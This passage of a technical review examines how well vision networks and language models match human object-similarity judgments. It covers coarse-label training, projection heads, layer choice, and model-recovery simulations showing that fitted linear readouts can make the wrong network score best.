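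The researchers derived the broad classes from a pretrained network, such as CLIP. They scaled its embedding of each image to length 1 and found the principal components of all the embeddings. For each component, an image got a 1 if its score was above the median and a 0 otherwise. The first n digits define 2ⁿ classes. With three components, for example, images with the digits 1, 0, 1 form one of eight classes. CLIP's first component mainly separates natural objects from manufactured ones. Each digit divides the images in half, but the classes differ in size. The eight CLIP-derived classes contain between 94,073 and 221,129 images.

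The new networks learn only from these class labels, not from CLIP's embeddings. But the labels carry some of what CLIP learned about which images belong together, so the networks do not learn from three bits of information per image alone.

To compare a network with people, Mehta and Bonner averaged its activity over all the photographs of each THINGS concept. They measured the dissimilarity of two concepts as one minus the correlation between their activity patterns, and did the same with the 66-dimensional SPoSE embedding. The score was the Spearman correlation between the two tables of dissimilarities. They used 370 concepts to choose the network's best layer and the other 1,484 to compute the score.

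When the labels came from CLIP or AlexNet, training on two classes gave a better match than training on 1,000. The score kept rising up to eight classes and then levelled off. A simple convolutional network similar to AlexNet, trained on eight CLIP-derived classes, also scored higher than ten pretrained networks, including DINOv3 and two versions of CLIP. The researchers did not test its advantage over these networks statistically, and the networks also differ in training images and architecture.

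Networks trained on coarse classes predicted human similarity judgments better than a 1,000-class network, even though they saw only 10,000 images and it saw about a million. In ResNet-50, ConvNeXt and a vision transformer, coarse training did as well as or better than 1,000-class training, although each condition had only one trained network.

### Which coarse labels work

Both the content and the number of the classes matter. Networks that Mehta and Bonner trained on classes derived from the principal components of raw pixels matched brain responses much less well than networks trained on the other coarse labels.

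They also took classes from WordNet, a hierarchy of English nouns, by replacing each ImageNet category with a broader one. Networks trained on these classes matched human similarity judgments better than the 1,000-class network when there were 10 or more classes, but not when there were two, three or four. With labels derived from DINOv3, the improvement was not significant for two or four classes, so the result for two classes depends on the source of the labels.

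Another test used eight classes defined by hand from three distinctions: natural or manufactured, small enough to hold or larger, and indoor or outdoor. Networks trained on these classes also matched human similarity judgments better than networks trained on 1,000 classes, so useful coarse labels do not have to come from a pretrained network. They did slightly worse than networks trained on the eight CLIP-derived classes.

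### What a fitted readout might change

Mehta and Bonner used ridge regression to predict brain scan responses at each point in the visual cortex, but they did not test human similarity with a fitted readout. Without fitting, eight classes were enough to match the 1,000-class network in higher visual areas. With fitting, networks trained on eight classes came close to the 1,000-class network, and networks trained on 32 matched it. Coarse training therefore still worked well for brain responses after fitting, but these results do not show whether it would keep its lead on human similarity.

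An invented example shows how the lead could disappear. Suppose a 1,000-class network gives a dog the embedding (1, 2), a cat (1, −2) and a car (−1, 2). The first feature separates animals from vehicles, and the second reflects a detail people ignore. The dot products are −3 for the dog and cat, 3 for the dog and car, and −5 for the cat and car, so the cat is the odd one out.

An eight-class network might have the same features, but with the second a quarter as strong. The dot products are then 0.75, −0.75 and −1.25, and the car is the odd one out. A diagonal readout could turn the first network's embeddings into the eight-class network's by multiplying the second feature by 0.25, and the two networks would then make identical predictions.

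A readout could also reverse the ranking. Training on eight classes gives a network little pressure to keep the differences between breeds of dog, and a readout could not restore differences that were lost. CLIP's low score may understate how well it would do with a readout, because the CLIP networks in the gLocal experiments predicted the THINGS choices much better after fitting.

Mehta and Bonner report that the eight-class network did better than the 1,000-class one for 82% of concepts, and on average in all ten broad categories they examined. However, they scored each concept by its similarities to all the other concepts. A network can do well on this measure by separating animals from everything else, even if its similarities among animals don't match people's judgments.

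### Matching objects without their labels

Takahashi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences*, used a test that is more sensitive to such detail. They compared 24 trained networks and three untrained ones with a SPoSE embedding of the THINGS choices. An algorithm receives the table of human dissimilarities D and the network's table D′, but not which rows belong to the same object. It looks for the matching Γ that minimises

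Σ (D_ij − D′_kl)² Γ_ik Γ_jl

where Γ_ik is the weight with which human object i is matched to network object k. The matching rate is the share of the 1,854 objects that receive their highest weight for the correct partner. By chance, this would be about 0.05%.

The method is closely related to RSA. The squared difference (D − D′)² expands to D² + D′² − 2DD′. In a one-to-one matching, the sums of D² and D′² are fixed, so minimising the total squared difference means maximising the sum of DD′. This is equivalent to relabelling the network's objects to maximise the correlation between the tables. RSA measures the correlation under the correct labels, while the matching rate measures how many objects keep their correct labels in the best relabelling found.

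Suppose the human distances between A and B, A and C, and B and C are 1, 2 and 3, and the network's are 1, 3 and 2. With the correct labels, the correlation is 0.5. Swapping A and B in the network raises it to 1, so the algorithm chooses the swap and matches only C correctly. A network can therefore have a moderate RSA correlation and a low matching rate.

These are approximate results for the main groups of networks, using the matching with the lowest cost:

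| Training | RSA correlation | Matching rate | Same broad category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | 0.4 | Up to 10% | Above 40% for the best |
| Self-supervised contrastive | 0.4 | Chance | Chance (15%) |
| Contrastive, then labels | 0.45 | Up to 10% | Above 40% for the best |
| Masked autoencoding | 0.1 | Chance | Chance |
| CLIP | 0.5 | About 20% for the best | About 50% for the best |

Networks trained on labels and networks trained by contrastive self-supervision have similar RSA scores, but their matching rates differ more clearly. Probing also gave nearly equal results for these two objectives in the matched ResNet-50 comparison. The matching test may give a different result because it requires each object to have a distinctive pattern of similarities, while odd-one-out accuracy depends mostly on broad differences between objects. An eight-class network might therefore do poorly on the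 matching test, though Mehta and Bonner did not test one.

The matching rates are less stable than the table suggests. In the lowest-cost solutions, many networks trained on labels or captions were also at chance. The algorithm can stop at a poor solution, so Takahashi and colleagues ran it 500 times for each network and also reported the highest matching rate among the runs. By this measure, most networks trained on labels or captions reached about 10%, while the best self-supervised network reached 1.46%. Choosing the best run requires knowing the correct answers, but they made the same selection when estimating chance.

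Takahashi and colleagues conclude that linguistic information is important for fine-grained similarity. Their best evidence comes from SimCLR networks that they tested before and after further training on ImageNet labels. The architecture and images stayed the same, and the matching rate of two of the networks rose from chance to about 10%. But labels also group photographs into categories, which might help even if the labels were arbitrary symbols. CLIP's larger advantage is harder to attribute to captions, because the CLIP networks also learned from different images.

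### Projection heads and the choice of layer

The scores of self-supervised networks also depend on which layer researchers take the embedding from. During training, many of these networks have a large backbone with a few extra layers on top, called the projection head. The training loss applies to the head's output, but researchers usually discard the head after training because the backbone's output works better for classification.

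Aubret, Triesch and Teulière (2026), in *Your Self-Supervised Projection Head Captures Object Co-Occurrence Statistics*, tested both parts on about 4 million THINGS choices. They measured the human similarity of two objects as the fraction of triplets containing both in which people paired them. They compared these values with the network's cosine similarities using Kendall's tau. If there are no ties, tau is the proportion of comparisons that the two sets of values rank in the same order minus the proportion they rank in opposite orders.

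| Network | Backbone | Head, block 1 | Head, block 2 | Head, block 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo-v3, ResNet-50 | 0.178 | 0.198 | 0.090 | None |
| BYOL, ResNet-50 | 0.183 | 0.227 | 0.080 | None |
| VICReg, ResNet-50 | 0.177 | 0.210 | 0.134 | 0.235 |
| MoCo-v3, transformer | 0.181 | 0.190 | 0.229 | 0.216 |
| DINO, transformer | 0.305 | 0.285 | 0.311 | 0.280 |

In every network, some block of the head matches people better than the backbone's last layer. The gain ranges from 0.006 for DINO to 0.058 for VICReg. Part of this gain could come from selection, because each head figure is the highest of several steps within a block, while the backbone has only one figure. DINO's gain is small enough for this to matter. Each pair of objects appears in only about seven of these triplets, so all the values are lower than they would be with better human data.

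Aubret and colleagues attribute the head's advantage to training, which gives similar embeddings to two random crops of one photograph. They estimate that under standard settings about 15% of these pairs show different objects, such as food and a fork, so the head may learn which objects tend to appear together. Across 101 layers from many networks, those that better reflected how often objects appear together in photographs also tended to match human similarity better, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. The backbone was generally better than the head at recognising an object's category.

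The choice of layer can change the ranking of training objectives. The backbones of the three ResNet-50s score almost the same, but with the best block of each projection head, VICReg scores 0.235, BYOL 0.227 and MoCo-v3 0.198. The best block is the last one for VICReg but the first for BYOL, whose last block scores far worse than its backbone, so no fixed choice of block is best for every network. Mehta and Bonner avoid guessing by choosing the layer on one set of concepts and scoring it on another.

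A fitted readout might make the choice of layer less important, because the head computes everything from the backbone's output. The head cannot add information about the image, only make some of it easier to use. A linear readout on the backbone could reproduce the head's linear first step, but generally not its later nonlinear steps. Aubret and colleagues did not fit a readout, so it is unclear how much of the head's advantage would remain with one.

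### Layers of language models

Linhardt, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2025), in *Cat, Rat, Meow*, made a similar comparison using words in place of pictures, testing 32 language models with between 270 million and 9 billion parameters. In their task, people see an anchor word and choose which of two other words is closer to it in meaning. The dataset has 2,539 triplets, each with at least 17 answers.

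At each layer, the model's choice is the word whose embedding has the higher cosine similarity to the anchor's. The score is the share of triplets on which this choice matches that of most people, and guessing would give 50%. At their best layers, models with only basic training on text scored between 59% and 82%, and models also trained to follow requests (instruction tuning) scored between 77% and 82%.

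Individual people agree with the majority 82% of the time on average, which Linhardt and colleagues describe as human-level performance. As with the Levels data, a model can score higher than this because the target is the majority's answer. The models make systematic errors. With "cat" as the anchor, most people choose "meow" over "rat", but every model without instruction tuning chooses "rat".

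Accuracy tended to rise until the later layers, but the pattern differed between families. In one OpenELM model it rose fairly steadily through the first two thirds of the layers, while in one Gemma 2 model it peaked twice. Comparing all models at their final layer, or at the same relative depth, would therefore favour some families.

Instruction tuning made a large difference in some model families and almost none in others. It raised the accuracy of the four Qwen 2.5 models from 66–67% to 78–80%, but the Llama models gained only one or two points. Model size had no consistent effect, and the most accurate model without instruction tuning was an OpenELM model with 450 million parameters.

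Size mattered much more when the instruction-tuned models answered the same questions in words. The smallest Qwen model answered 44% correctly and the largest 79%, although their embeddings reached 80% and 79% respectively. A small model's embeddings can evidently have suitable similarities even when the model can't use them to answer a question.

### Prompted answers from language models

This gap affects how to interpret *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models* (Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues, 2025), which relied on prompted answers. They asked each of 77 models 35,000 questions about which of two objects was more similar to a third, with objects drawn from 128 THINGS concepts. They then fitted a 30-dimensional embedding to each model's answers and compared it with the human SPoSE embedding.

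The comparison uses Procrustes analysis, which shifts, rotates and rescales one set of points to bring it as close as possible to another. The score is

R² = 1 − (remaining squared distance) / (total squared variation in the human embedding)

Procrustes analysis measures distances between points, unlike McFadden's R², which is based on the probability of choices. It fits a transformation to human data, but it cannot stretch some dimensions more than others, so it cannot reweight features as a linear readout does.

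Studdiford and colleagues then used a regression to estimate the contribution of each model property while holding the others constant. Instruction tuning was the strongest predictor, with a coefficient of 0.13. Wider internal layers and a longer maximum input also predicted a better match, with coefficients between 0.04 and 0.05. The number of parameters correlated with the score at 0.45 but had no significant effect in the regression. The abstract also lists the size of the attention heads among the strongest predictors, but the regression does not support this.

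Training on images as well as text predicted a lower score, though the study included few such models. The models also differ in many ways the regression could not include, such as the content of their training text, so these results do not establish causes.

Because the study uses only answers, it cannot show which layers match people best or separate better similarities from a better ability to answer the questions. Linhardt and colleagues' results suggest that instruction tuning can improve both, but that it changes the similarities little in some model families.

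Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, tested a language model's internal representations directly on the THINGS choices. They gave LLaMA3-70B a series of descriptions, each paired with the word it described, then a new description without its word, and took the representation from which the model predicts that word. Cosine similarities between these representations predicted 52.4% of the choices, against a ceiling of 67.7%.

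That is about as good as the best zero-shot score for CLIP's convolutional networks (52.8%), although people judged photographs and LLaMA3-70B learned only from text. Text alone therefore seems to capture much of what determines these choices, which fits the finding that semantic dimensions predominate in the human embeddings. The model did worst when people relied on colour or texture.

### Comparison with a probed NLL

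None of these scores can be compared directly with the NLL of a probed network. The correlations, matching rates and Procrustes R² describe whole sets of similarities and don't assign a probability to any one choice. Spearman's correlation and Kendall's tau also ignore the size of differences. If one network gives three pairs similarities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.9, 0.89 and 0.1, the order is the same. But a softmax at the same temperature would make the first pair clearly the most probable in the first network, and the first two pairs almost equally probable in the second.

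The accuracies for LLaMA3-70B and for the word triplets come from similarities, which researchers could convert into probabilities by fitting a temperature. The word triplets would suit this well because their repeated answers make it possible to estimate the entropy floor. This would give an NLL without a linear readout. The NLL might not be very good, because Linhardt and colleagues found only a weak correlation, below 0.4, between how clearly a model's similarities favoured one word and how strongly people agreed.

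For image networks, the most useful test would be to fit the same readout to Mehta and Bonner's eight-class and 1,000-class networks and compare their NLL on choices about new objects. If the eight-class network still predicted choices better, its embedding would probably contain more of the information people use, in a form a linear map can recover. If that advantage disappeared, coarse training may mainly have changed the weight of each property, although a flexible readout can also hide real differences between networks.

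## Can the score identify the right model? The simulations of Avitan and Golan

A linear readout can make very different networks predict human choices almost equally well. For instance, Muttenthaler and colleagues found that a network trained on labels and one trained on captions both reached about 61% accuracy with a linear readout. When scores are this close, the highest-scoring network may not have the most human-like representation. We cannot use human data to measure how often this happens, because nobody knows the true human representation.

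In a simulation, the researcher knows which network produced the choices. Avitan and Golan used a test called model recovery. They generated artificial choices from one network, fitted to those choices all the candidate networks, including the original, and checked whether the original got the highest score. If another network often scores higher, the method's results on human data deserve less trust.

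### One simulated experiment

Of the 20 candidate networks, 11 were trained on labels, six were self-supervised and three were trained on images and text. Avitan and Golan first fitted a full map W for each network to about 4.5 million THINGS choices. CLIP's ResNet-50 had the highest accuracy, 59.6%, followed by ViT-L/16, trained on labels, with 59.3%. The best results are about eight points below the noise ceiling, although Avitan and Golan describe them as close to it.

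Each simulation then has five steps:

1. Divide the 1,854 images at random into three equal groups. One group provides the test triplets and the other two provide the training and validation triplets. No triplet mixes images from different sets or appears in THINGS.
2. Choose one of the fitted networks as the generator. Compute its three choice probabilities for each triplet and draw one choice at random from them.
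3. Fit a new W to the artificial choices for all 20 networks, including the generator. Each W starts as the identity matrix, and the validation triplets determine the strength of the penalty.
4. Measure each network's accuracy on the test triplets. Repeat with each group of images as the test group, and average the results.
5. Count the simulation as a success if the generator has the highest average accuracy.

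The generator has to be refitted because nobody knows the right map in a real study. Avitan and Golan ran this procedure 30 times for each generator, for a total of 600 simulations per dataset size. They tried 18 sizes, up to 4.2 million training triplets. Picking a network at random would succeed 5% of the time.

### Matching the variability of human answers

If a generator always chose the most similar pair, its choices would be far more consistent than human ones, and the test would be too easy. Avitan and Golan therefore adjusted each generator's temperature T until the average probability of its top choice matched their human noise ceiling of 67.8%.

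Suppose the pairwise similarities are 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2 in one triplet and 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 in another. At T = 0.216, the top choices have probabilities of 86% and 49%, which average about 67.8%. The generator is therefore much more consistent on the first triplet than on the second.

If T were chosen by minimising NLL on human choices, a network that predicts people poorly would get a high temperature. Its artificial choices would then be noisier than a better network's, and it would be harder to recover for that reason alone. Matching the ceiling avoids this problem, but it does not match the whole pattern of human disagreement, because disagreement can be spread across triplets in many ways that give the same average.

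### The penalty on W

Like gLocal, Avitan and Golan's method uses a penalty that pulls W towards a scalar matrix, mI, instead of towards zero. Substituting the best m, the average diagonal entry, into ‖W − mI‖² gives a formula that no longer contains m:

R(W) = ‖W‖² − tr(W)²/p

Here tr(W) is the sum of the diagonal entries and p is the number of features. If W has rows (2, 0.5) and (0, 1), then ‖W‖² is 5.25 and tr(W) is 3, so the penalty is 5.25 − 9/2 = 0.75. If the rows are (2, 0) and (0, 2), the penalty is zero, whereas the usual penalty, ‖W‖², would be 8.

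The two penalties gave similar accuracies on the human choices, with each at its best strength. A statistical test found them equivalent to within five percentage points of accuracy. Many of the networks differ from each other by less than that, so the test does not rule out differences between the penalties that could change the networks' ranking.

### How often the generator won

Recovery improved with more data but was still below 80% at the largest size:

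| What the winner should identify | Training triplets | Success rate | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The generator, among 20 networks | Thousands | Below 20% | 5% |
| The generator, among 20 networks | 100,000 | Below 50% | 5% |
| The generator, among 20 networks | 4.2 million | Below 80% | 5% |
| The generator, among 30 networks | 4.2 million | About 70% | 3% |
| The generator's type of objective, among 30 networks | 4.2 million | 73.7% | 36% |
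| The generator's type of architecture, among 30 networks | 4.2 million | 70.3% | 50% |

The chance rates assume that every network is equally likely to win. The three types of objective are supervised, self-supervised and image-text, and the two types of architecture are convolutional networks and transformers. A caption in the paper gives about 72% for objectives instead of 73.7%.

The result for objectives is worse than it may seem, because the winner automatically has the right type of objective whenever the generator wins. With 30 networks, the generator wins about 70% of the time, and counting any network with the right type of objective as correct adds only a few points. So in most of the failures, the winner had a different type of objective from the generator, and a researcher who used the winner to infer which objective produces human-like representations would have been wrong.

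Networks with more features have more parameters in W, which might give them an unfair advantage. To test this, Avitan and Golan reduced every network to its first 500 principal components, so that each W had 500 × 500 entries, but recovery did not improve.

The errors were also systematic. CLIP's ResNet-50 often won on choices that other networks had generated, and four of the 20 networks had an average rank worse than second on their own choices. If those four always lost and the other 16 always won, recovery would be 80%, so a few networks could account for most of the errors at the largest size.

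The recovery rate therefore differs from the probability that a particular winner is right. Suppose that CLIP's ResNet-50 wins all 30 simulations in which it generated the data, and also wins 60 in which another model did. Its recovery rate is 100%, but it generated the data in only a third of its wins. These numbers are invented, but the problem is relevant to the human data, where the same network has the highest score.

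In addition, the best-scoring model in the simulations counts as the winner, however small its lead. A researcher who required a clear lead would make fewer false claims but leave more comparisons undecided.

### Why a network can lose on its own choices

If the generator kept its original map, no other network could be expected to beat it, because its probabilities produced the choices. It loses because its new map, estimated from a limited number of noisy choices, differs from the original.

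Random variation in the test set explains little of this in the largest simulations, where each test group has about 525,000 triplets and the standard error of an accuracy near 67% is therefore less than 0.1 percentage points. It matters much more in the smallest simulations, which have a handful of test triplets.

Each simulation also trains on the same number of images, about 990, however many triplets it uses. At the largest size, each pair of images appears in about 26 triplets. But if a network has 2,048 features, the training images can cover at most about 990 directions of its embedding. The choices give no information about how W should treat the other directions, and those may matter for new images. This cannot be the whole explanation, because recovery was no better with 500 features, which is fewer than the number of training images.

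Avitan and Golan looked for causes in the networks' geometry, meaning the distances between their embeddings of the THINGS images. They correlated each network's distances before and after fitting W to human choices, using a version of Pearson's correlation that allows for dependence between distances. One minus this correlation is the network's shift. They also measured the effective dimensionality of each embedding:

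ED = (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_p)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λ_p²)

where λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along the principal components. Four components with equal variance give an ED of 4, while variances of 9, 1, 0 and 0 give 1.2.

| Network | Accuracy on human choices | Shift | ED before | ED after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ResNet-50 | 59.6% | 0.17 | 47 | 16 |
| ViT-L/16 | 59.3% | 0.21 | 88 | 50 |
| ResNet-50, labels | 55.6% | 0.39 | 131 | 85 |
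| EfficientNet-B7 | 52.5% | 0.55 | 138 | 218 |
| NASNet-Large | 51.1% | 0.52 | 259 | 118 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 50.7% | 0.62 | 68 | 53 |

The last three networks were among those that often failed to get the best score on the choices simulated from them. Their original geometries were far from that of VICE, the embedding fitted directly to human choices, and fitting W changed them a lot. Fitting moved the geometries of all the networks towards that of VICE and so made them more alike.

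A regression on 11,400 pairs of generator and rival supports this explanation. The outcome was the generator's accuracy minus the rival's. This gap was larger when the rival's geometry had shifted more (standardised coefficient 0.495) and smaller when the generator's had shifted more (−0.228). It was also smaller when the generator had a high effective dimensionality after fitting (−0.455), perhaps because a map that uses many directions is harder to estimate.

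The evidence on dimensionality is weaker. When Avitan and Golan replaced ED with a different measure, intrinsic dimensionality, it had no significant effect, but the effects of the shifts remained. The causes are also hard to separate with ten predictors and only 20 networks. Inception-ResNet-v2, for instance, was hard to recover despite its fairly low ED.

The penalty may also contribute, because it pulls each network towards its original similarities, and the artificial choices always come from a geometry already moved towards the human one. A network that starts near this geometry, such as CLIP's ResNet-50, needs only a small change to W, while the network that generated the choices may need a large one. Avitan and Golan compared the two penalties for accuracy on human choices but not for model recovery, so the size of this effect is unknown.

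### The trade-off between accuracy and identifiability

If flexible maps make networks hard to tell apart, simpler maps should help. Avitan and Golan repeated the simulations with no fitting, with a diagonal W, and with a thin W. Recovery was better with the less flexible maps, but those maps predict human choices less accurately. The scores on the human data show the networks moving closer together as the maps become more flexible:

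| Form of W | Average accuracy | Lowest | Highest | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fitting | 43.2% | 36.9% | 53.7% | 16.8 points |
| Diagonal | 49.4% | 39.9% | 55.8% | 15.9 points |
| Thin, 30 outputs | 55.7% | 51.2% | 59.4% | 8.2 points |
| Full | 55.5% | 50.7% | 59.6% | 8.9 points |

A diagonal map adds about six points of accuracy and leaves the range almost unchanged. Letting W mix features adds another six points but cuts the range by nearly half. A full map is no more accurate on average than a thin one, so there is little reason to accept any loss of identifiability from using it.

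In the simulations, the generator and the candidates always had the same kind of map. When there was no fitting, the artificial choices came from a network's original similarities, and the generator had nothing to estimate. This shows that zero-shot evaluation can identify the right network if people's similarities match that network's without any reweighting, but it does not show that a study of people should avoid fitting.

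If people instead use a reweighted version of a network's features, the wrong network could easily score best in zero-shot evaluation. Measuring this risk would require generating choices with a fitted W and then comparing the networks without fitting, a combination Avitan and Golan do not report. Fitting moves every network towards VICE, so networks that already resemble VICE would probably score best, whichever network had generated the choices.

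### Would negative log-likelihood recover more?

Avitan and Golan fit W by minimising NLL but choose the winning model by accuracy. They do not test selection by NLL in the main paper or the appendices, so their recovery rates apply only to selection by accuracy.

NLL can separate models that accuracy cannot. Suppose the generator and a rival have the same top choice on every triplet, and both split the remaining probability evenly between the other two options. The generator gives its top choice a probability of 90% on half the triplets and 46% on the other half, while the rival always gives it 68%. Both have an expected accuracy of 68%, so accuracy favors neither. The generator's expected NLL is 0.73 and the rival's is 0.85. Changing the rival's temperature cannot lower its expected NLL, because 68% is already its best constant probability.

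There is also a general argument for comparing models by NLL. The likelihood ratio of two models is the probability one gives to all the observed choices divided by the probability the other gives them. Over N choices, its logarithm is N times the difference between the models' NLLs. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, when one of two fully specified distributions produced the data, a likelihood-ratio test detects the alternative at least as often as any other test with the same false-alarm rate.

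*Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) uses this lemma to help explain why the ordinary logarithmic score can distinguish forecasts better than scores that give extra weight to extreme events. *Model Comparison and Calibration Assessment* (2022) reports simulations in which scores derived from the NLL also did well, but it identifies no clear theoretical result on which score is most efficient in general.

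The lemma does not guarantee that NLL will identify the right model with linear readouts, because it assumes that one of the two distributions being compared is the true one. After refitting, even the generator's probabilities are only estimates. NLL could help most in small datasets, where it would extract more information from each test choice. With millions of choices, the main problem is the fitted map. If the refitted generator gives worse probabilities than CLIP's ResNet-50, NLL will favour CLIP too. A generator that is overconfident about new images could even lose by more under NLL.

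Other simulations show that the choice of score can affect model selection. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *No Universal Winner in Model Selection*, generated responses from a set of 20 features and compared that set with a second set in which they had replaced some of the features. When the responses were a weighted sum of features, regression identified the right set more often than RSA with Spearman's correlation, but not more often than RSA with Pearson's.

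Gao and colleagues simulated brain scans and found that fitting feature weights improved the held-out match for both the right model and its rival, but did not consistently make the right model easier to identify. This agrees with Avitan and Golan's main result, although the two studies used different data and fitted different maps.

Testing NLL in the THINGS simulations would be straightforward, because the fitted networks already assign a probability to every choice. Researchers could evaluate the same networks on the same test triplets with both NLL and the original score, then count how often each score identifies the network that generated the choices.

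### When the right model is not among the candidates

The candidates in the simulations always include the correct model, but those in a study of people do not, because human representations are not pretrained networks with a linear map applied. Avitan and Golan therefore treat model recovery as a necessary but not sufficient test of the method.

A comparison on real data can at most identify the candidate closest to people. Which candidate is closest may depend on the maps allowed, since zero-shot evaluation and a full readout can rank networks differently.

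Avitan and Golan describe earlier simulations in which Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023) removed the correct network from the candidates and tested whether the winner came from the right family, convolutional or transformer. An unfitted similarity measure did not distinguish the families well. With linear regression, the winner was somewhat less likely to come from the wrong family, so fitting does not always make identification worse. However, the simulations used noiseless network activations, so the task was much easier than predicting human choices.

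### Choosing images on which the models disagree

Avitan and Golan's first remedy is to change the stimuli. If two networks predict the same answer for most random triplets, those triplets provide little evidence about which network is better. The paper suggests that better sampling matters at least as much as more data, but its simulations vary only the number of random triplets, so they do not test that suggestion.

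*Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (Guo, Schütt and colleagues, 2026), on which Golan was a senior author, tested the idea with faces. It compared six networks with the same VGG-16 architecture but different objectives or training images. Each of 864 participants arranged sets of six face pairs by how dissimilar the two faces in a pair looked. Each network's score was the Spearman correlation between its order and the participant's.

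To find useful faces, the researchers treated each network in turn as the generator. They compared its predictions with those of a second copy of the same network, trained from a different random start, and with those of the rivals. They then used gradient ascent to adjust the faces so as to raise the average of

−exp(−10 × (correlation with the second copy − highest correlation with a rival))

This formula gives the most weight to cases where the wrong network would win. Raising the difference from −0.2 to 0 improves the value from −7.4 to −1, while raising it from 0.2 to 0.4 improves it only from −0.14 to −0.02.

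In simulations, the optimised faces gave higher recovery than random ones for all three kinds of face. They also helped with real participants. No two networks differed significantly on random computer-generated faces seen from the front, but two networks trained on synthetic faces did significantly worse than the other four when the faces were optimised.

Optimised stimuli can expose differences between networks, but the ranking still depends on the kind of image. A network trained to infer the shape, texture, pose and lighting behind an image was among the best on the simpler synthetic faces, while one trained to identify people in photographs was the best on photorealistic faces. Across all conditions, these two and an ImageNet classifier were statistically tied for best.

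Guo and colleagues chose each network's best layer using other participants' data but did not fit any weights to human judgments, because fitting might hide the effect of the training objective. The method would have to change for linear readouts, because if researchers chose triplets on which the original networks disagree and then refitted every W to the answers, the disagreements might disappear. They could instead fit W on random triplets, choose new triplets on which the fitted networks disagree, and test on those without refitting.

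### How flexible should a readout be?

The second remedy is to constrain the readout. Avitan and Golan suggest requiring the transformed embeddings to be non-negative, as SPoSE's are, or estimating a distribution over the weights instead of a single best value. They also suggest limiting the map to the kinds of differences that exist between individuals. The third remedy is to build networks whose training or architecture makes them more human-like, so that W has less to correct.

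Removing all flexibility would also be a mistake if the same representation can take different forms in different brains. *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers should allow a model exactly the kinds of map needed to predict one brain's activity from another's.

Thobani and colleagues first tested this on copies of one network trained from different random starts. A good map should match the same layer across copies while keeping different layers apart. A strict method that matched individual units did worse on this test than linear regression because it often failed to match the same layer in two copies. A very flexible map, itself a seven-layer network, matched the same layer well but made different layers harder to tell apart. A linear map that also accounted for the network's nonlinear activation function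 did best. They conclude that accurate prediction and correct identification need not conflict if the map has the right form.

Linear maps have not solved the identification problem for neural activity either. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues, 2026) compared 47 vision models with brain scans of ten people watching short videos. In most brain regions, several quite different models were effectively tied with the best one. In almost every region, the best models with fitted linear maps predicted a person's brain activity at least as well as another person's brain did.

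Höfling and colleagues then added a stricter test. Each brain region resembles some regions more than others, in a pattern that is similar across people. A model of a region should reproduce this pattern, but even top-ranked models often failed to. Höfling and colleagues argue that a high score may be enough for a model to be useful for prediction, but claims about how the brain computes need stronger evidence.

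For odd-one-out choices, the equivalent of Thobani and colleagues' approach would be to find the simplest W that maps one person's similarities onto another's, then restrict networks to maps of that kind. THINGS averages about 380 choices per participant, far too few to estimate a full map for each person. Researchers would need many more choices from the same people, or a much simpler map.
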